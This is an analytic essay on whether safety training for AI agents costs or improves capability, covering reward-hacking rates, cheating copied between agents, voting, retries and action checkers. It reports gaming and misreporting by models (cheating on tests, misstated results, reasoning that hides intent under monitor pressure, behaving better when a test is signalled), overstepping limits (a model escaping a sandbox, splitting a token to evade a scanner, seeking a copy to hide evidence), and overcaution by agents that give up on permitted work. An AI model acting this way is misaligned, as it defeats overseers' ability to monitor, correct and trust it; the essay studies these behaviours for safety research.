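| Twice as common | 1.2 | 577 | 0.9 months |
| Five times as common | 1.8 | 385 | 3.1 months |

These figures are invented, and the experiments so far are compatible with any row.

To help narrow this down, Filan proposes training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgment as approval. A game of Go has about 200 moves and an indisputable result, so the program's strength would show how far an agent can surpass its overseer on a long task. For agents, a developer could train three copies of a model that has not yet had outcome training: one on outcomes, one on outcomes plus step scores, and one with MONA. The developer could then compare them on tasks of different lengths with hidden final checks.

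## Safety training that makes agents more reliable on long tasks

Safety training can also make an agent more reliable. If it lowers fatal errors from 1.0 to 0.9 per thousand steps, the agent's 50% step horizon grows by 11%, from 693 steps to 770. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the trained agent would be about half a month ahead of the untrained one. On tasks that differ in difficulty as much as METR's do, the time horizon would grow by about 7%.

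This gain is as easy to miss on a short benchmark as a loss is. On ten-step tasks, the success rate would rise only from 99.0% to 99.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a developer would need either about 1.5 million graded steps or about 3,800 tasks of 500 steps for each model. A developer who tested only short tasks might drop useful training because it seemed to make no difference.

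The gain depends on what share of the agent's fatal errors the training removes. Suppose it removes one kind of mistake that ruins a task once every 5,000 steps. An agent that made 1.0 fatal errors per thousand steps in total would then have a 25% longer step horizon. For a better agent that made only 0.4, the horizon would double.

### How the scoring of cheating changes the horizon

An agent may pass the tests by writing code that cheats, but its user still has no working program. METR therefore normally counts runs with reward hacking as failures. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

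| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Excluding them would also exaggerate the model's ability if the model cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't do. METR judges from other evidence that the model isn't far ahead of its competitors in software and research.

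The choice of scoring also affected the estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. An AI-generated article on gentic.news, credited to Smith, gives the model a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's usual scoring and 13 hours if cheating counts as success.

Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Sol never to cheat, and the model then failed every task it used to cheat on. If cheating had counted as success, its measured horizon would fall by about 96%, equivalent to a delay of more than 16 months, although users would have lost nothing of value.

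The agent gains capability only if it honestly solves some of the tasks it used to cheat on. Suppose an agent solves 40% of eight-hour tasks, cheats on 20% and fails the rest. If it stops cheating and solves a quarter of that 20%, its success rate rises to 45%. On a curve with Claude Opus 4.5's slope, that corresponds to a horizon about 30% longer. If it solves half, the horizon is about 69% longer. We can't tell from METR's three figures which is more realistic, because when a model cheats on a task, we don't learn whether it could have done the work.

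### How much less some models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested how often leading models cheat in 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of cases, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% (InternetUA, 2026, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*). This wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, but the models differ in many ways, so the test can't isolate the effect of safety training.

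A model may also cheat less because of signs that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

On a broader set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two had tied in Gray Swan's test. Some of Fable 5.2's runs looked honest at first because it misreported which numbers its code used. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, a developer who relied on tests that Fable 5.2 could recognise would greatly overestimate how much training had reduced cheating.

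### Cheating that spreads between agents

One agent's cheating can also affect others that work with it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Agents cheated if they made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that input.

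Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 among single agents given that sentence and fell to 4 of 68 among team agents with an empty record who were not given it.

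When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Many agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that had been caught. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

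Warnings from honest teammates worked well only if the earlier cheat hadn't already been marked as accepted in the record. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

The effect carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. The gap nearly disappeared, to 39% against 32%, when a new agent did the second problem and could see only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

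These experiments measure willingness to cheat rather than lost capability, since no honest agent could pass the faulty test. They still suggest that preventing the first cheat matters more in a team than tests of single agents indicate. If 16 agents work on a problem like this and each has an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will, and the others may copy it. Lowering each agent's chance to 1% would reduce that to 15%.

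Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 runs where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but tested only one Anthropic model. Another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Honest reports and calibrated confidence

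Honest failure reports can save a larger project, though they leave the agent's own time horizon unchanged because a reported failure is still a failure. Suppose a project has ten stages, and an agent completes each correctly 90% of the time but always claims success. The chance that all ten stages are correct is 35%. If the agent reports half of its failures and someone repairs them, that chance rises to 60%.

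Faisal gives an example from Gray Swan's tests in which an agent left its user without this information. The agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. It then finished without filing a report.

Agents could also state how confident they are in their work. An agent's confidence is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which tasks failed. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but their ability to tell successes from failures has not improved consistently and has sometimes worsened.

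The tracker evaluates 15 agents on GAIA and τ-bench using 12 measures of consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, but overall reliability improved only slightly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. In a later update, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

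One measure, outcome consistency, is

consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. It is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds in half. An agent can therefore score well by failing every time. On the tracker's leaderboard, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, and an agent with 79.1% accuracy has 0.81.

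An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes more useful but less consistent. Consistency can therefore improve slowly even while time horizons grow rapidly. Researchers at Princeton University argue that the progress in calibration and safety shows that deliberate effort works, and that developers don't yet seem to be aiming for consistency. If so, training aimed at consistency might produce gains that ordinary capability training has missed.

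### Remembering instructions on long runs

An agent that forgets an instruction may do something unsafe or deliver the wrong work. OpenAI had this problem with the long-running internal model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In one evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them publicly on GitHub. The model worked in a sandbox, a restricted environment designed to block outside access, but found a way out after an hour. Earlier models had given up on posting the results.

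In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program was running, so the scanner never read the whole token.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it:

- It built new evaluations from the incidents.
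- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which kept it aligned for longer.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.
- It let users see and control more of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried to fix a frozen system with a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

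Of the kinds of safety training considered here, training a model to remember instructions probably has the best chance of increasing its capability, because a customer's requirements are instructions too. If forgotten instructions caused a fifth of an agent's fatal errors, eliminating those errors would put it about 1.2 months ahead in capability. But OpenAI gives no figures for how much the training helped and doesn't say whether it also made the model better at its tasks.

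An agent can also remember an instruction but misunderstand it. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions.

### Checks before irreversible actions, and too much caution

An agent can't undo some mistakes even if it notices them, so it has good reason to check before it acts. In the Princeton results, wrong charges and refunds were still the most common safety violation, even though the newest models broke the rules much less often overall.

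Suppose an agent makes one fatal error per thousand steps. Twenty of those steps are irreversible actions, and the agent gets 1% of them wrong, which accounts for a fifth of its fatal errors. A check that caught 80% of these mistakes would lengthen the agent's step horizon from 693 to about 825 steps, or 19%. But if the check also made the agent abandon the task before 0.8% of its correct irreversible actions, the new failures would cancel the gain.

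Pausing an agent unnecessarily does less harm than stopping it outright. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been reducing needless interruptions. After a false alarm, the user can tell the model to continue, so the interruption delays the task but doesn't ruin it. An agent working overnight could still lose many hours if nobody is available to answer.

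Tests of good conduct can miss excessive caution. Opus 5.5 correctly reported the faulty test in all 84 runs, but those runs can't show whether it would also wrongly report a sound one. The earlier OpenAI models that gave up when they hit a restriction were safer than the long-running model, but a model that gives up easily will also abandon difficult work it has permission to do. Developers should therefore test a more cautious agent on long, harmless tasks with obstacles it is allowed to overcome.

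### The case for a negative alignment tax

Some researchers think that safety methods that also improve capabilities deserve more attention. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, argues that the alignment tax could be negative, rather than zero at best as is usually assumed, if the properties that make a system safe also make it more capable. Companies will pursue more capable AI anyway, so competition would lead them to adopt such methods without anyone having to persuade them to accept a loss.

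The essay's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. It points out that GPT-4 was far more useful and better aligned than the base model it came from, and that the leading companies all adopted the method. It also presents OpenAI's o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both capability and safety. A commenter notes that OpenAI doesn't say in o1's public documentation whether it used step-level rewards.

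The comparison with a base model makes the tax look too low, because base models aren't trained to follow instructions. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained only to be helpful. One commenter expects that removing the preference for harmless answers would make a model more capable, in which case the safety part of the training still reduces capability. Another says developers should also count what they could have gained by spending the same money on capability.

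A third commenter says that safety research could, on average, make today's models more capable even if safe advanced AI remained harder to build than dangerous advanced AI. The essay's defenders accept this point, and say they mainly want methods that would make the safe design the more competitive choice.

### Why these gains may not pay for restrictions

Suppose a developer combines reliability training that lengthens an agent's time horizon by 11% with a training restriction that shortens it by 10%. Together they leave the horizon almost unchanged, but the restriction still makes it 10% shorter than it would be with the reliability training alone. A rival that uses the reliability training without the restriction therefore still gains an advantage.

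The gain would offset the cost of safety training only if the developer couldn't get it without the restriction. For example, step-level supervision might teach an agent to work more carefully in a way that outcome rewards can't.

Developers may not adopt all the safety training that would benefit them on their own. The high cheating rates of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash suggest that some developers could still gain a lot from it. Measuring how much task horizon their agents lose could persuade them to adopt it, but would give them no reason to accept restrictions that make their agents worse.

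### Reliability in a model that might be scheming

A more reliable model could still be scheming, since a schemer would also behave well while it expected people to be watching. Fable 5.2's response to one added line shows that a model can behave much better when it believes it is in a test, though it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is scheming.

GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassured METR in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misalignment. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

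How developers reduce the faults therefore matters. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that penalised agents when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intentions. METR praises OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

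If a model is scheming, reliability training could also make it more dangerous. A hidden plan that needs 500 correct steps would succeed 61% of the time if the model makes one fatal error per thousand steps, and 78% of the time if it makes half as many. The model would also make fewer of the mistakes that might reveal the scheming.

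## Making up for lost reliability with checks, votes and retries

A developer may be able to recover lost reliability while the agent runs by generating each step several times, checking the agent's work, or starting again after a failure. The restricted agent could then do tasks as long as those it could do before the restriction, but it would need more computation. The increase can be tiny if errors are random and the steps are easy to separate. It is much larger if the agent has to repeat whole tasks, and repetition can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

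### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg can hold disks along the way. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out the whole solution in one go usually fail with more than five or six disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the fairly small model gpt-4.1-mini to solve the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

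The system makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The model doesn't see the rest of the record, so earlier answers in it can't cause new mistakes.

The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other, with k = 3 in the full run. It also discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter answers. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

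### The price of a lower step accuracy under voting

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for a vote. The vote then picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

When step accuracy p is close to 1, the chance that a vote goes wrong is roughly (1 − p)^k. With k = 3, a step accuracy of 99.9% leads to about one wrong decision in a billion, and 99.8% leads to about eight in a billion. The chance of getting all s steps right is the chance that a vote goes right, raised to the power s.

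| Lead required (k) | Million-step success at 99.9% | Million-step success at 99.8% | Answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 35% | 1.5% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 3.0 |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 4.0 |

The average number of answers per step is about k / (2p − 1). For k = 3, that is 3.006 for the unrestricted agent and 3.012 for the restricted one. For a 95% chance of success, both agents need k = 3, so the restriction adds only 0.2% to the computation. For a 99.5% chance, the restricted agent needs k = 4 and about a third more computation.

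Voting with a fixed k widens the gap between the two agents. Doubling the error rate makes a wrong decision four times as likely at k = 2 and eight times as likely at k = 3. At k = 3, this cuts the 50% step horizon from about 690 million steps to 86 million. A developer who compared the agents only at k = 2 might think the restriction was ruinous, although raising k to 3 would make up for the lost reliability.

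Longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead. At 99.9% accuracy, raising k by one is enough for a task about a thousand times as long; at 99.8%, it is enough for a task about 500 times as long. The total cost therefore grows as s × ln(s), only slightly faster than the length of the task. The votes for one step can run in parallel, so they need not slow the agent down.

The restriction adds more computation if the developer would not otherwise have used voting. To get back to the original 693-step horizon, the restricted agent could vote with k = 2 on half of its steps, which would take 50% more computation. A time horizon alone wouldn't show this increase. Ord makes a similar complaint in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* about METR's graph, which shows how long a task agents can do but not what the work costs. A developer comparing two agents should therefore give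 them the same budget.

### What the work has to be like

Voting on every step requires work that divides into small steps. In the Hanoi puzzle, the model needs only the position of the disks and the last move. An agent repairing software may need to know what it has already tried, why it chose a design and what the user said an hour ago. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the model could follow a plan, not whether it could make one. Meyerson and colleagues say it is not yet known which tasks cannot be divided this finely.

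With larger steps, much of the extra computation caused by the restriction returns. If each call had to cover 1,000 of these moves, two attempts would often contain different errors and so fail to match. The restricted agent would then need 2.7 times as much computation as the unrestricted one, according to the paper's formula.

The system must also be able to tell when two answers are the same. Hanoi moves can be matched exactly, but two good repairs to a program may share hardly any lines. A language model could judge whether two repairs are equivalent, though it would make some errors. In an early test of a more general system, agents voted on how to split up multiplication problems as well as on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

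Finally, the errors have to be independent. In two runs on a sample of 10,000 Hanoi moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper reproduces, the model treated the bottom disk of a peg as the top one and so chose the same illegal move each time. The right answer still won because it was more common than any wrong one.

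### Errors that every vote shares

If the model usually gets a step wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. When the right answer comes up 40% of the time against a single wrong alternative, it wins the vote 23% of the time at k = 3 and less than 2% of the time at k = 10.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces swap places. Using the same kind of voting with k = 3, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 143 moves, 16% with 168 and none with 195. It made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. In a typical error, it chose the right move but left one piece out of a long row of identical ones when it wrote down the new position.

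Their remedy gives the model more context on difficult moves. If several separate answers disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes on what these predictions have in common. This raised success on the 195-move puzzle from zero to 76%, but used about 4.7 times as many tokens as voting alone. It also can't help when all the first answers make the same mistake, because the system then accepts that answer immediately.

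Even a small share of repeated errors limits what voting can do. Suppose 1% of an agent's errors fall on steps that it nearly always gets wrong. At an overall error rate of 0.1%, that is one step in 100,000. Voting could lengthen the step horizon from 693 to about 69,000, but adding more votes could not lengthen it further. If a restriction doubled the number of these steps, it would halve that maximum, just as doubling the overall error rate halves the horizon without voting.

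A training restriction could easily create errors that repeat across samples. The earlier agent that learned to use an outdated exchange rate might use it in every vote, and one that learned to refuse a harmless action will probably refuse it in most samples. A developer could estimate how much of the lost reliability voting could recover by running both models ten times on the same steps and counting the steps that each gets wrong in most runs. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more random over longer reasoning, which is encouraging because voting removes random errors.

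Using several different models may help, but they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

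Voting can't produce a right answer if every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition maths and found that all of them failed the same 5.2% of problems. That is about two and a half times the rate predicted from how often pairs of models fail together, though it rests on only 17 problems. Combining models may work better for small mechanical steps. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggled with different moves in the checkers puzzle, so a mixed group might get past steps where a single model would fail.

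### Retrying the whole task

When an agent can't vote on individual steps, it can attempt the whole task again. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give the expected cost as

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate.

An agent with a 25% success rate needs four attempts on average to succeed once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that someone can tell when one has succeeded.

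The number of attempts needed rises steeply with task length under the simple formula p^n. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the agent retries until its result passes a check that accepts all correct results and 5% of wrong ones.

| Steps in the task | Attempts per success at 99.9% | Attempts per success at 99.8% | Accepted results that are wrong at 99.9% | Accepted results that are wrong at 99.8% |
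|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 8% | 24% |
| 2,000 | 7.4 | 55 | 24% | 73% |

On 1,000-step tasks, the restricted agent costs 2.7 times as much per success as the unrestricted one. It also delivers three times as many wrong results, because each extra failure is another chance for a wrong result to pass the check. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same effect in maths problems, where an answer that passed an imperfect check was more likely to be wrong the more attempts the model had needed.

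If people do the checking, their time may cost more than the computation. Suppose it takes a person a fifth as long to review a 1,000-step task as to do it. With the unrestricted agent, reviewing enough attempts to get one success would take 54% of the time needed to do the task by hand. With the restricted agent it would take 148%, so doing the task by hand would be quicker. In *Agent Economics*, Stakenborg (2026) likewise describes the cost of an agent's success as growing exponentially with task length, while the cost of human work grows in proportion to it. People are therefore cheaper beyond some length, and Stakenborg finds that cheaper computation barely changes that length.

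Real tasks differ in difficulty, which limits what retries can achieve. The earlier agent that always solves 45% of tasks, never solves another 45% and solves the rest half the time could raise its score from 50% to at most 55% by retrying. Similarly, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified include 26 that none of the 175 submitted systems solved.

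Retries could still recover most of the score this agent loses to a restriction. Doubling its errors lowers its score by 2.5 points on a single attempt, but with ten attempts per task and a reliable check, its score would fall only from about 55.0% to 54.4%.

Starting again is also dangerous if the failed attempt has already changed something. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software avoids this by recognising a repeated request, but an agent writes a new request each time, which may not match the original. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

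In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent would not have restored the account's original name.

### Checking each step

A reliable check on each step makes retries take far less work, because the agent repeats only the step that went wrong. With a perfect check, a 1,000-step task would take an average of 1,001 attempted steps at 99.9% accuracy per step and 1,002 at 99.8%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that perfect checking removes the logarithmic overhead that methods based only on repeated sampling can't avoid on some tasks.

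Language models are far from perfect checkers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested eight of them as judges of maths solutions. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers but also 50.7% of the wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine judgments raised these figures to 95.5% and 53.4%, so repeated judging mostly made the panel more lenient.

Even a judge this poor could help an agent, much as better recovery from its own errors would. If it accepted and rejected an agent's steps at the same rates, it would raise the restricted agent's step horizon from 346 to about 636, close to the unrestricted agent's 693. The restricted agent would have to repeat about 7% of its steps, and the judge would have to check every attempt. But the same judge would raise the unrestricted agent's horizon to about 1,270 steps, so the restriction would still halve the agent's horizon for a developer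 who already uses such checks.

### What it costs to block unsafe actions

Developers can also make an agent safer by checking its actions as it runs and blocking those that break the rules. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the safety version, the same model also planned each action and checked it against the company's rules. This used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as letting the agent act directly.

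The study's title calls the tradeoff "horizon dependent", where the horizon is the maximum number of turns in a conversation, not the length of the task. The table shows GPT-OSS-20B's success on airline tasks, including successes that broke the rules.

| Turn limit | Acting directly | With planning and safety checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| 15 | 22.7% | 22.0% |
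| 30 | 22.7% | 23.3% |

The checks appeared to reduce success when the turn limit was tight, but the difference disappeared with more turns. In the other three combinations of model and domain, the gap at five turns was under three points and its direction varied. In a separate test on retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further, up to 80, added nothing. These results don't measure how the overhead of checking changes with task length.

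The checks did little to produce safe successes. In the retail tasks, they caught 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals, but the model completed only 0.6% of tasks without breaking a rule. Most of its violations involved invented customer or order numbers, and a single violation that the checks missed made a run unsafe.

Sah and colleagues also report that agents rarely recovered after a block, with recovery rates from almost zero to 21%. The lowest rate for GPT-OSS-20B is based on only three blocked actions. Across all runs with a checker, the success rate was 21.3% when there was neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7% when there was only a rejection, and 7.7% when there were both. A rejection alone therefore seems to have done limited harm to task completion.

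These models fail most of the tasks even without checks, so their success rates are weak evidence about leading agents, which may be much better at finding a permitted alternative. The extra computation is more likely to be similar for leading agents, because a checker as large as the agent has to read much of the same record before every action.
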